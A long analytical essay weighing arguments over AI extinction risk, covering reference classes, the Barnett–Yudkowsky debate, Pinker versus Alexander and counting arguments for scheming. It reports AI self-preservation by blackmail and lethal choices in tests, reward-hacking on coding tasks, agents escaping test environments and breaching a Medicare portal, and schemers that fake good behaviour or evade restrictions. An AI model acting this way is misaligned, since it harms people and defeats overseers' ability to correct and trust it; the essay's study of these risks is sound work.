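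The prediction that AI will cause extinction combines two claims. One is that developers will build AI far more capable than people, and the other is that such AI would kill everyone.

The claim about capability seemed extraordinary until recently, and the philosopher Dan Williams still has doubts about it. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) writes that crazy things rarely happen, and that the arrival of superintelligence within a few years would be the largest and fastest change in human history. But he also describes how badly forecasters with such doubts have done. In a 2022 tournament, a group of superforecasters, people with a proven record of successful prediction, gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI did so in July 2025, and in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic used Claude to prove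 the Riemann hypothesis. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress most and AI experts somewhat less. For the most part, only the leaders of AI companies had been too optimistic, and only slightly.

Williams concludes that no argument for scepticism is decisive, and that the strongest ones dispute only the speed and scale of the change. People can no longer dismiss the claim about capability just because it sounds strange, although the forecasters who correctly predicted olympiad medals may still be wrong about extinction.

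People disagree about what would be extraordinary once very capable AI exists. Sceptics think it would be extraordinary for a commercial product to turn on its makers and kill them all. Those who expect catastrophe think it would be extraordinary for people to keep control of something much more capable than themselves for as long as it exists. If the second group is right, the claim that AI will be safe needs unusual evidence.

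Neither description should be accepted without argument. "AI kills everyone" and "people stay safely in charge" are each one specific outcome among many. AIs might instead run most things and leave people alone, or people might lose some control and later regain it. Someone who doubts that humans could control a superintelligence still has to explain why losing control would end in extinction and not in one of these intermediate outcomes.

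Expert opinion also makes it harder to call AI risk an extraordinary claim. More than half of the AI researchers in the 2024 AI Impacts survey put the chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome at 10% or more, and Alexander adds that 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority. They could all be mistaken, but physicists don't give perpetual motion a 10% chance, and a sceptic who puts AI risk in that category has to explain why so many AI researchers don't.

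### Choosing the past cases

People usually judge how surprising a claim is by comparing it with past cases. The group of cases they choose, called the reference class, can affect the answer more than any later evidence does.

Laplace's rule of succession turns a record of past cases into a probability for the next one. It adds one to the number of cases in which something happened and divides by the total number of cases plus two. Suppose one person counts 100 major technologies, none of which destroyed humanity. The rule gives the next one a 1 in 102 chance of doing so, or about 1%. Suppose another person counts ten encounters between a weaker group and a much more capable one, five of which ruined the weaker group. The rule gives 6 in 12, or 50%. Both people then see evidence that is five times as probable if AI is dangerous as if it is safe. The first person's estimate rises to about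 5% and the second's to 83%. I invented the counts, but many other choices would also leave the two estimates far apart.

The record of past technologies is reassuring, but it could not have included one that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to record it. It could have included smaller disasters, and no accident with a new technology has killed even a hundredth of the world's population. That is real evidence for the optimists, although it comes from machines that had no goals and did not resist repair.

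In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) recalls past predictions of doom. After the First World War, many people said the next war would wipe out European civilisation. H. G. Wells later declared that the end of everything we call life was close at hand. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau thought nothing could prevent a nuclear world war. The Cold War then ended with hardly a shot fired, and Mueller thinks the alarmists moved on to Japan, China, terrorism and now AI.

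Mueller's list contains only failed predictions. A fair count would also include warnings that came true, and give some credit to people who expected a terrible second war in Europe, since that war killed tens of millions. Warnings can also help prevent what they predict. He agrees with a *New York Times* editorial that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to, but people seldom decide to restrain something that nobody has warned them about.

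Mueller also complains that the new alarmists have made themselves hard to refute. If they give a 10% chance of extinction within a decade and everyone survives, they can say they were 90% right. He is correct that survival would be only weak evidence against them. Someone who thought a 10% risk and a 0.1% risk equally plausible at the start of the decade would still have about 47% confidence in the higher figure at the end. But a long series of such forecasts could be refuted together. If people had given 10% to each of 30 independent dangers, and were right, the chance of surviving them all would be only 4%. Mueller's case would be stronger if the earlier alarmists he cites had given probabilities that could be tested in this way.

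Pessimists usually draw analogies to encounters with more capable rivals. People wiped out the dodo without hating it, and the fate of most large animals now depends on human decisions. But dogs and rats do very well among people. Developers can also train an AI and discard versions they dislike, whereas dodos had no control over what the sailors who landed on Mauritius were like. And less capable people often control more capable ones. A shareholder can employ a thousand engineers, for example, though the shareholder relies on courts and police that the engineers cannot overpower.

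Each reference class is based on a feature that AI has, so the choice between them should depend on which feature determines the outcome. The record of past technologies is a good guide only if people would survive the first serious failure of a superintelligence.

### Parables, real misbehaviour and the generous coworker

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make the fullest case that the evidence for catastrophic AI risk is thin. They run Mechanize, so a successful campaign to slow AI would hurt their business, though that doesn't make their arguments wrong. They chose to answer Yudkowsky and Soares's book because, they say, people who warn about AI have no single standard argument. Sceptics have a similar problem. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found many sceptical interviews and opinion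 pieces but hardly any scholarly work that develops the case systematically.

Barnett and colleagues accept that nobody can be expected to produce an unfriendly superintelligence as proof. But they argue that a theory about future systems needs evidence from present ones, and they found almost none in the book. One of its three parts is the story of Sable. The chapter explaining why AIs would have the wrong goals devotes about 800 words to a conversation between two aliens and more than 1,400 to a fictional AI called Mink, and it cites almost no research.

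In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares list real cases of troubling AI behaviour. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in testing. In a hypothetical situation that Anthropic constructed, several models chose to kill a person to save themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks, Grok called itself "MechaHitler", an update made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and chatbots drove some users to delusion and suicide. Yudkowsky and Soares think these cases are what one would expect if AIs had alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that humans do everything on the list, and that AIs rarely behave this way.

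That answers the claim about alien drives well, but it is much less reassuring about danger. Blackmail is harmful whether the motive is alien or human. The essay argues that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should accept superintelligent AIs that are morally similar to humans. But some humans have abused absolute power, so a reader may not want either. Rarity helps, but less so when a developer runs millions of copies of one model, because every copy has the same faults.

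Yudkowsky and Soares think a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about what is going on inside it, because developers train it to sound friendly. They argue that many different goals could make an AI enjoy playing a nice character, and they expect most of those goals to turn out badly once the AI has power. Barnett and colleagues reply that the same could be said of anyone. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office may be generous or may be planning to poison everyone, but they argue that nobody should take the poisoning theory seriously without specific evidence of murderous intent.

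The cookie example works because everyone has met many coworkers. The prior probability that one is a poisoner is tiny, and cookies that would look the same whether or not they were poisoned don't change it. People have no such experience of minds made by training, and the two sides dispute the prior for those minds. The example shows that suspicion needs a reason. Yudkowsky and Soares have offered one, an analogy with evolution, so their case depends heavily on whether that analogy is sound.

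### Evolution and training

Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, yet it produced people who like ice cream and use contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that a training process that rewards one thing can produce a mind that wants another. Developers train modern AI by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes a small change to each number inside a model so that its output scores better. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that after enough of this training, the model's goals will be complicated and almost impossible to predict.

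Barnett and colleagues think evolution is the wrong comparison for gradient descent. Evolution can change only the genome, which holds far less information than a brain and none of what an animal learns in its lifetime. It therefore shapes behaviour crudely, through genes that build a brain, which then learns on its own. Gradient descent changes every connection in the network directly. They think it is more like the learning within a single human life, which is fairly predictable. For example, a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

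They are right that gradient descent has much finer control, and this makes the ice cream analogy weaker than the book's argument requires. But a trainer can reward only what it can observe. If two sets of internal goals lead to the same answers in training, gradient descent does not directly favor the better one, however many connections it can adjust. The child in their example also starts with human instincts, and some children raised in strict cultures do not become what they were raised to be.

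Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cheating is a useful case because both sides can explain it. If its training rewarded passing tests, then it also rewarded cheating to pass them, even though the developers didn't want that. So "you get what you train for" may be true without being reassuring. Much depends on whether people can still reward what they want when a model's work becomes too difficult for them to check.

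### One try or many

Even if training often goes slightly wrong, Barnett and colleagues expect people to fix the faults, as they did with cars and planes. They note that language models became much more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5. OpenAI achieved this by releasing models, observing problems and patching them, not by solving alignment once and for all.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this method will stop working at what Alexander calls the point of no return. Engineers can test their ideas only on AIs that are too weak to kill everyone, but those ideas have to work the first time they are used on AIs that could.

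Barnett and colleagues question the sharp line between AIs that people could shut down and AIs that could conquer the world. Microsoft would be hard to shut down but can't conquer the world, and they expect AIs to spend time at similar intermediate levels of power. They also imagine people genetically engineering their children to be smarter over many generations. The enhanced people would eventually be able to defeat everyone else, but society would have had time to notice problems and adjust. Yudkowsky and Soares instead compare the situation to trying to enslave young dragons. The dragons will burn their captors when they mature, and it hardly matters whether they grew up quickly or slowly. Barnett and colleagues object that nobody knows anything about how dragons mature.

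If AIs gain power gradually, there is still a point after which they could win, but people get more practice with weaker systems before reaching it. That practice is useful if weak and strong systems fail in similar ways and weak ones don't hide their faults. It is much less useful if a system behaves well because it can tell that misbehaving wouldn't yet succeed.

The time available for practice also matters, and AI developers don't have generations to practise. Williams cites an assessment by the research organisation METR, which found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen almost twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before, probably mostly because AI is helping to build AI. Engineers can still learn from each version, but they have less time to find a subtle fault before the next one arrives.

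### Whether anyone can test the claim

Barnett and colleagues' most serious charge is that no observation could refute Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations unlike anything in its training, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone, but Yudkowsky and Soares treat this good behaviour as compatible with their theory. Barnett and colleagues call this closer to theology than to science, because it relies on long chains of abstract reasoning about beings that don't exist and ends in a choice between salvation and the end of the world.

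Defenders of the warning reply that it concerns systems able to win a conflict with humanity. An AI that wanted power but knew it would lose would have a reason to cooperate, so the theory predicts good behaviour from today's weaker systems. But systems usually acquire abilities gradually, so there should be a period in which some AIs have bad goals and are too clumsy to hide them. If nobody ever saw clumsy attempts, that would count against the theory.

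Defenders also argue that if pessimists and optimists expect the same behaviour from every AI before the dangerous point, no early observation can favour the optimists either. Whether a theory is testable depends on the rival it is compared with. People who expected capable, general, goal-pursuing AI made a risky prediction compared with those who thought it was impossible this century or expected AI to remain a passive tool, but not compared with those who expected the same AI and thought it would be harmless.

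This is logically correct, but neither side treats all the early evidence as neutral. Yudkowsky and Soares cite blackmail and cheating in support of their theory. If bad behaviour makes the theory more probable, good behaviour has to make it less probable. Suppose someone gives the theory a 50% chance, and thinks a certain test would reveal bad behaviour 60% of the time if the theory is true and 20% if it is false. Bad behaviour would then raise the probability to 75%, and good behaviour would lower it to 33%.

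The same rule applies to Barnett and colleagues. They count good behaviour as evidence against the theory, so they can't dismiss all bad behaviour by calling it human. They concede that flattery and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly, are the most plausible future risks because present systems already show them. But they don't explain how bad these behaviours would have to become to change their minds about extinction.

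Both sides have to explain events in 2026. An OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other targets, an incident that the focus groups described earlier were told about. An OpenAI agent also breached a portal for Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, takes the Medicare breach as proof that the real danger from AI is mundane, and thinks that the laboratories' fixation on a "machine god" is making that danger worse.

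The two incidents make the pessimist's view somewhat more likely, because both are more probable if developers struggle to contain their systems than if containment is easy. Neither involved a plot to kill everyone, though, and an agent can break into a system just because doing so helps with its assigned task. The incidents also suggest a test for which the two sides should predict different results. The case for learning by iteration gets stronger if developers fix these faults and more capable agents stop breaking in, and weaker if each generation finds new ways to break in.

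Mathematical models might seem a safer way to test the argument than building the systems. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, examine what such a model would have to contain. They start from Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Their extreme version of it is the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued far enough, would cause human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true, but set out an argument for it:

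1. People cannot specify what they value perfectly, because ideas such as "happy" or "alive" are hard to define in physical terms.
2. An AI with an imperfect goal has a reason to disrupt its surroundings, since it can use almost anything as a resource.
3. Enough disruption would kill people, who depend on those surroundings. The AI might also remove them first because they would object.
4. Restrictions won't hold a sufficiently powerful AI, because the real world offers too many ways around them.

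To illustrate the last step, they imagine a clever robot that must stay inside a chalk circle. It could talk a person into acting for it, build a second robot that nobody told to stay put, or damage its own cameras so that it can't see the line. It could also do something its makers never thought of.

A model that tests this argument has to represent each step. It can't give the AI two buttons marked "help" and "harm", because that assumes away the difficulty of defining harm. The AI must be able to take apart nearly anything in its world, and some outcomes must represent human extinction. The AI's restrictions have to be part of that world, or the AI must have some other way around them. The modellers also have to try to make the model reasonably accurate. Chess, for example, is a poor model of medieval war. For a rigorous proof, experts must be able to find a strategy for the AI and show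 that it is nearly the best. They can do this for some kinds of poker, but not for a simulation of the real world.

Each requirement complicates the model, so one detailed enough to test the argument may be too complicated to analyse. Experiments could replace theory, but they might require building increasingly powerful AI, which is dangerous if the hypothesis is true. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suggest that extinction from AI might be "invisible" to current science whether or not the risk is real.

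They haven't proved that such a model is impossible, and they note that researchers might be able to study parts of the problem separately. Their hypothesis also assumes an AI with unlimited power to pursue its goal, and such an AI may never exist. But if their suggestion is right, the lack of a rigorous demonstration is not evidence of safety, because it would be missing whether or not the danger is real. For the same reason, it is very hard to justify Yudkowsky's near-certainty, or any probability above 95%, for a danger that science can't yet examine.

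### Pinker's objections and Alexander's answers

Like Barnett and colleagues, Pinker is impatient with abstract argument. In a passage quoted in *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he calls the discussion "unmoored" from psychology, evolutionary biology, the history of technology and real AI. He says its participants start with a couple of assumptions and then add one dubious step after another.

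Pinker's open letter to Alexander lists four arguments, beginning with one about intelligence. Pinker thinks people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a quantity that can keep increasing, from animals to dull humans to clever ones to an all-knowing machine. He regards any intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that can't know more about the world than it could learn by observation and experiment.

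Alexander replies that he needs only an ordinary comparison of intelligence. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point a model will be more intelligent than people. He adds that mental abilities tend to go together. People who do well on one kind of test usually do well on others, a pattern psychologists call *g*. Researchers have found something similar in rats, primates and birds. The AI models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in those skills.

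Alexander is more convincing than Pinker on whether one system can be smarter than another overall, but Pinker is right about experiments. Even a brilliant system would need data to design a drug or a virus, and cells take time to grow. The need for experiments could slow a takeover that depends on new biology or new factories. It would do less to slow one that depends on hacking or persuasion, where a system can test its ideas quickly and cheaply.

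Much of Alexander's letter is about Pinker's record. According to Alexander, since around the time of GPT-2 in 2019, Pinker has doubted at every stage that AI would get much smarter than it already was. In 2022 both men joined an email debate about whether larger language models would overcome the failures of smaller ones. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also took part. Aaronson recalls in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* that Pinker and Marcus were struck by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were struck by its abilities. For example, GPT-3 could not work out how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and then adds another. Alexander predicted that bigger models would stop making such mistakes, and reports that Pinker guessed they wouldn't.

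GPT-4 could add the trophies. In 2023 Pinker observed that AI still failed to infer that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that AI would improve exponentially. Alexander responds with a chart of AI's improvement since then, and says that an internal OpenAI model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

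The pessimists have also made poor predictions. Barnett and colleagues point out that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models, and did not predict that AI with today's command of language and reasoning would be so easy to make friendly. Pinker underestimated how capable AI would become, and Yudkowsky underestimated how well capable AI would behave, so an observer who went by past performance alone would raise both estimates. It is unclear how much better behaviour to expect, since the hardest systems to control are still to come.

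Pinker also doubts that intelligence brings a desire for power. Readers commenting on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* quote him mocking the idea that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". They reply that nobody needs to assume such a lust, because an AI with almost any goal would find it useful to stay switched on, gather resources and keep its goal from changing. This idea is known as instrumental convergence. Swoboda and colleagues explain that the AI would want these things only as means to something else.

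This correction is fair, but it leaves Pinker with a narrower objection. Instrumental convergence shows that power would be useful to an AI that pursues its goal persistently and without limits, but not that training produces such AIs. A system that answers a question and then stops has little use for power. Systems that work for weeks on open-ended projects are closer to what pessimists fear, and companies have good commercial reasons to build them.

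Pinker is also scornful of the numbers. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical letter to both men, quotes him calling extinction estimates "moods with decimal points". The economist Tim Harford makes a similar complaint in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026). When Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, Harford suggested that people who can't keep track of all the considerations were making up a number.

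Nobody has a record of forecasting extinctions, but calling a scenario "preposterous" also assigns it a very low probability. If a 25% estimate is only a mood, Pinker's confidence that most of these scenarios are absurd might be one too. He does propose something better when he tells Alexander that bets should be about verifiable predictions. A bet on extinction is useless because no winner could collect. Pinker and Alexander would have to bet on earlier events, such as whether agents keep escaping from test environments, and first agree whose view each result would favour.

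### The strength of the claim

Holden Karnofsky, who has spent years funding and writing about AI safety, shares many of the pessimists' fears, but he thinks people have a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if safety work hardly grows from its present size and produces no great surprises. He argues that good luck might be enough, and that the burden of proof is on those who are sure it won't be.

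Karnofsky reasons that a takeover is a fairly specific event and that many things affect whether it happens. AIs of roughly human ability might turn out to be easy to align. Developers could set AIs to watch one another, and could search aggressively for faults before release. Trustworthy AIs might then outnumber dangerous ones and help people contain them. Karnofsky has heard three main objections: that AI will pass human level too fast for any of this to help, that even human-level AI will have dangerous ambitions, and that a few bad AIs could defeat many good ones. He finds each plausible but less than 50% likely.

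None of this makes the risk small. If each objection had a 40% chance of being right, and they were independent, the chance that all three are wrong would be about 22%. When Karnofsky writes of a real chance of success, he means a chance above 10%. He is arguing against the view that disaster is practically certain, and his argument doesn't support the view that it is practically impossible.

The amount of evidence a person needs depends on how far they want to move from an uncertain starting point. Suppose someone starts at 5%, the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. To reach 95%, they would need evidence 361 times as probable if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. To get down to 0.1%, they would need evidence about 53 times as probable if AI isn't going to cause a catastrophe as if it is. By this measure, Yudkowsky has more to prove than Pinker, but anyone who calls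 the risk negligible also has a good deal to prove. Someone who says only that the risk is a few per cent, or that nobody knows enough to rule it out, has much less to prove.

### Where the two sides part

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the source of the disagreement in long interviews, where people have hours to explain their views. They used AI models to extract arguments about AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, from April 2018 to March 2026. The models found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. Koçak and colleagues then compared each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one, leaving out pairs from the same speaker. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the remaining 9,182 pairs.

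For each contradictory pair, the models identified the root disagreements, meaning those that would remain if the speakers settled everything else. If people disagreed about every kind of claim equally often, the two columns below would match.

| Kind of claim | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
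| What is already true | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Claims about causes and forecasts made up a much larger share of the speakers' disagreements than of their premises, and claims about facts a much smaller share. The speakers disagreed relatively little about values, as one would expect when both sides want to survive. In arguments about AI companions, values accounted for about a third of the disagreements, because people differed over whether a relationship with a machine is worth having.

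Yann LeCun, for example, expects AI to improve gradually and thinks people will have AI assistants at least as smart as any AI that tries to manipulate them. He adds that every breakthrough in history has led to countermeasures. Roman Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because control would require enormously complex software to run for a century or more without a single bug, and adds that extinction leaves no second chance. Koçak and colleagues trace the dispute between them to three questions: whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety work to keep up, whether many good AIs could make a disaster recoverable, and whether the history of countermeasures is any guide to an unrecoverable disaster. The third question is about which reference class to use.

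Pessimists gave an average of 5.85 premises for each conclusion, compared with 5.47 for optimists. Koçak and colleagues wonder whether pessimists felt obliged to argue at greater length. If so, many of them may have accepted in practice that they had the burden of proof.

The guests on one podcast aren't a fair sample of everyone with a view. Speakers also often leave their values unstated, and the models tried to fill in unstated premises. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, but the models, not the reviewers, classified which disagreements were fundamental.

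The Forecasting Research Institute had reached a similar result by a very different method, an adversarial collaboration in which sceptics and worried experts worked together to find out why they disagreed. According to Koçak and colleagues, the experts' views hardly converged after months of structured discussion, but their differences again came mainly from forecasts and beliefs about causes rather than moral conflict. Some of those forecasts can be checked within a few years, including how quickly AI improves and whether developers can fix the faults they find. It is much harder to check in advance whether people could recover from losing control of a superintelligence, the question on which LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree most.

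## Whether an equally good optimistic argument cancels the argument for risk

For almost every argument that AI will lead to catastrophe, someone can offer a similar optimistic argument. If the two seem equally good, people may be tempted to stop worrying because they think the arguments cancel out.

Optimists often make a parity argument, which copies the form of another argument but reaches an opposite or absurd conclusion, to show that the form proves too much. Barnett and colleagues did this with the example of the coworker with the cookies, since the suspicion they were attacking would lead us to distrust any friendly person.

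People who say that two arguments cancel may mean that the pessimist's way of reasoning is worthless, because it would prove the opposite just as well. They may instead mean that the evidence for the two outcomes is equally strong. Or they may mean that the expected gain from powerful AI equals the expected loss, where each is the size of the outcome multiplied by its probability.

Only the claim about expected gain and loss would make someone indifferent between building powerful AI and not building it, and neither of the other claims supports it. Suppose one astrologer predicts that a house will burn down this year, and another predicts from the same chart that it won't. The owner should ignore astrology, but still has whatever reason there was before to buy fire insurance. Equal evidence doesn't make the stakes equal either. Someone who stakes a house against $100 on a fair coin toss has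 made a terrible bet, even though heads and tails are equally likely.

### Two arguments from power

The simplest argument for risk has two premises:

1. AI will be very powerful.
2. Anything very powerful could ruin everything.
3. So AI could ruin everything.

The optimist replaces "ruin" with "fix" in the pessimist's argument and concludes that AI could fix everything. Both conclusions can be true, just as a new drug could cure a patient or kill them, so the optimist's argument doesn't refute the pessimist's. It would be a good reply to someone who had concluded from AI's power alone that AI will *probably* ruin everything, because the same reasoning would show that AI will probably fix everything, and the two outcomes can't both be more likely than not.

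Zoellner, in *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, treats the pessimistic version as weak evidence. Zoellner starts from a prediction market's 13% chance of doom and counts all arguments of this kind together as one bit of evidence, a likelihood ratio of 2. That raises the odds from 13:87 to 26:87, a probability of about 23%. (Zoellner gives 30%, apparently by reading the odds as a probability.) Zoellner ignores the longer arguments because listing 100 reasons for optimism would be as easy as listing 100 reasons to be nervous.

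One commenter agreed that the arguments for doom were incomplete or bad, but thought the arguments for survival were too. In that case the starting probability matters most. The commenter could find no relevant past cases and started at about 50%. Rejecting the long lists of arguments on both sides did not settle whether to start at 13% or 50%.

In the odds formula, an argument that supports catastrophe and flourishing equally has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it leaves the prior odds unchanged. If those were the only possible futures, someone who began by giving catastrophe a 10% chance would still give it 10%, not zero.

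There are other possible futures, though, and this makes the optimistic argument even less of a comfort. Suppose someone expects AI to be a fairly ordinary technology and then accepts that it will be very powerful. Their probabilities might change like this:

| Future | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 1% | 20% |
| Flourishing | 1% | 40% |
| Ordinary | 98% | 40% |

The numbers are only an illustration. This person is now an optimist in one sense, because they think flourishing is twice as likely as catastrophe, but they also think catastrophe is 20 times as likely as they did before. Both outcomes became more likely as ordinary futures became less likely, so the optimistic picture doesn't cancel the risk. If AI's power had supported the two outcomes equally, each might have risen to 30%, and the risk would have been even higher.

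An optimistic argument can make flourishing more likely without making catastrophe less likely, because a future can include both or neither. Amodei's argument that AI could speed up biology mostly lowers the probability of futures in which medicine improves slowly. Buterin's argument that clean air and early detection could stop an engineered virus lowers the probability of catastrophe. Both may be encouraging, but Buterin's gives a much better reason to lower an estimate of extinction risk. Catastrophe can also follow flourishing, as it does in the race ending of *AI 2027*.

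### Counting possible minds

Showing that AI could ruin everything doesn't justify MIRI's claim that it very likely will. Counting arguments are one way to support that stronger claim. The reasoning is that an AI could have any of a vast number of goals, and very few of them are compatible with human survival, so it will probably end up with one that isn't. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, considers this the core of MIRI's position.

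Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, attack a version that the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith set out in a report on scheming. A scheming AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later. The argument goes:

1. An AI that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to score well in training.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal and still score well, because pretending to be helpful serves that goal.
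3. So there are more possible schemers that score well than non-schemers.
4. So, other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

Belrose and Pope's parallel argument replaces scheming with overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples and fails on new ones. A network that overfits can do anything on examples it hasn't seen, while one that handles them correctly has to compute something fairly specific. There are therefore far more ways to overfit than not to, so training should almost always produce a network that overfits.

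One example is a network that researchers trained to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. They trained it on 992 problems, and the number of functions that answer all 992 correctly has about 430 million digits. The fraction of those functions that also get more than half of the new problems right is too small for standard software to compute. Yet networks do learn to add. Larger networks can represent even more functions that fail on new problems, but they usually do better on new problems than smaller networks.

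Real networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new examples. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by rewarding networks for such failures, which produced networks that were nearly perfect on the training data and no better than chance on anything else. In one case, on a task where guessing gives 50%, ordinary training produced a network that was right 98.5% of the time on new examples, even though networks with very similar internal settings scored below 53%.

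### What the count leaves out

According to Belrose and Pope, both counting arguments go wrong by relying on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour any of them. It works for dice because manufacturers make each face equally likely to come up. In other cases the answer depends on how someone divides up the possibilities.

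*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses a puzzle called Bertrand's paradox to show how serious this is. In the puzzle, an equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle, and we draw a random straight line from one side of the circle to the other. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on what "random" means. It is one in three if we choose the line's two endpoints at random, one in four if we choose its midpoint at random from inside the circle, and one in two if we choose a random radius and then a random point along it as the midpoint. Similarly, counting possible goals, behaviours or network settings can give different probabilities for the same AI.

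In the comments on that post, one reader objected that friendly goals would make up a tiny share of possible goals under almost any sensible way of counting. The writer replied that this was a counting argument about counting arguments, and gave an example from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs. Evolution produces legs anyway, because they are useful to many animals. Nobody yet knows how hard it is to design a training process that favours friendliness as reliably as evolution favours legs.

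Gyges makes a similar comparison with some creationists' argument that a working protein could never arise by chance because so few possible proteins do anything useful. Evolution modifies proteins that already work and keeps the improvements, rather than drawing whole proteins at random. AI developers don't draw minds at random either, since they train each system on human writing, build on its predecessors and study the results. Gyges concludes that careless developers could still cause a disaster, but that nobody has shown one to be inevitable.

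These parallels defeat a claim of near-certainty based only on the number of bad possibilities, but they don't show that training leads to good possibilities. Evolution produced working proteins because it selected for them, and developers would need to select just as effectively for the goals they want.

### Replies to the parallel

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, argues that they should have weighted each possible function by the number of network settings that produce it. Simple functions usually have many more such settings than complicated ones, so a counting argument weighted this way correctly predicts that networks will learn to add. He thinks the same weighting still leaves a problem with goals. Specifying the particular goal "be helpful" takes more information than leaving the goal to chance, and a goal left to chance will probably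 be bad. Training might not correct this, because a capable schemer with any goal at all would give the right answers.

Byrnes concedes that deception takes more computation than honesty, since the system has to keep track of both the truth and its story, and that this is at least slight evidence against schemers. He also agrees that counting arguments provide negligible evidence of doom if an AI isn't capable of this sort of scheming.

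Another commenter had already cited an experiment by Langosco and colleagues against the counting argument. The researchers trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The AI learned to go right, whether or not the coin was there. Putting the coin somewhere else in a couple of per cent of the training games fixed the problem. Countless strange rules would also have fitted the new training games, but the AI learned the intended one. Byrnes replied that an AI like this is far too limited to scheme. The experiment partly supports both sides, because the AI did learn the wrong goal at first, but the researchers needed very little extra data to correct it. They also knew what had gone wrong and could see it on the screen, which would be much harder with an AI that was hiding its goal.

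That difference is the main weakness in the parallel with overfitting. Developers detect overfitting by testing a network on new examples, and they can discard any network that fails. A schemer would pass such a test if it could tell it was being tested. So training's success at avoiding overfitting is good evidence about faults that show up in testing, but much weaker evidence about faults that tests can miss, such as scheming.

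Belrose and Pope also consider whether goals should be treated differently from functions. If an AI had a "goal slot" that training could fill with anything, and separate machinery that pursued whatever goal was in it, spreading probability evenly over goals might make some sense. They doubt that training would produce this, because all-purpose machinery takes a lot of resources and a network usually does better by specialising. They think an AI's goals are just a description of how it behaves.

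Their example is a hospital planner that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a program trained on past cases rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. They expect that a planner considering vastly more plans would find absurd ones that happen to score well, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, but not a plot to blackmail the hospital. This is plausible for a narrow planner but less reassuring about general assistants, which already pursue a new goal whenever a user types an instruction. These assistants therefore have something like a goal slot, though users are supposed to fill it.

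Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. The parallel with overfitting can't justify that number, because even if it holds, it only removes one reason to expect scheming and returns the reader to a prior. An estimate as low as 0.1% needs positive evidence that training disfavours schemers, and they briefly offer some. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change only a little when the inputs change a little, while a schemer would have to turn on its makers in response to a subtle sign that it could now escape. Carlsmith prefers a looser argument, that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. He admits that this is "not especially principled", but it is a reasonable response to ignorance about how training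 shapes goals, and better evidence about that would replace it.

### A climb to Armageddon

Parity arguments can also accept the danger and attack the proposed response. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, start from the assumption that AI threatens humanity and conclude that safety measures may make things worse. (Cappelen and Hawthorne also worked on *AI Survival Stories*.)

They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk. It would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so a person who gave it to her would be exchanging a few broken bones for a possible death. The argument about AI has the same structure:

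1. AI will certainly suffer a safety failure, such as an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure, so we should expect AI to be more powerful when it happens.
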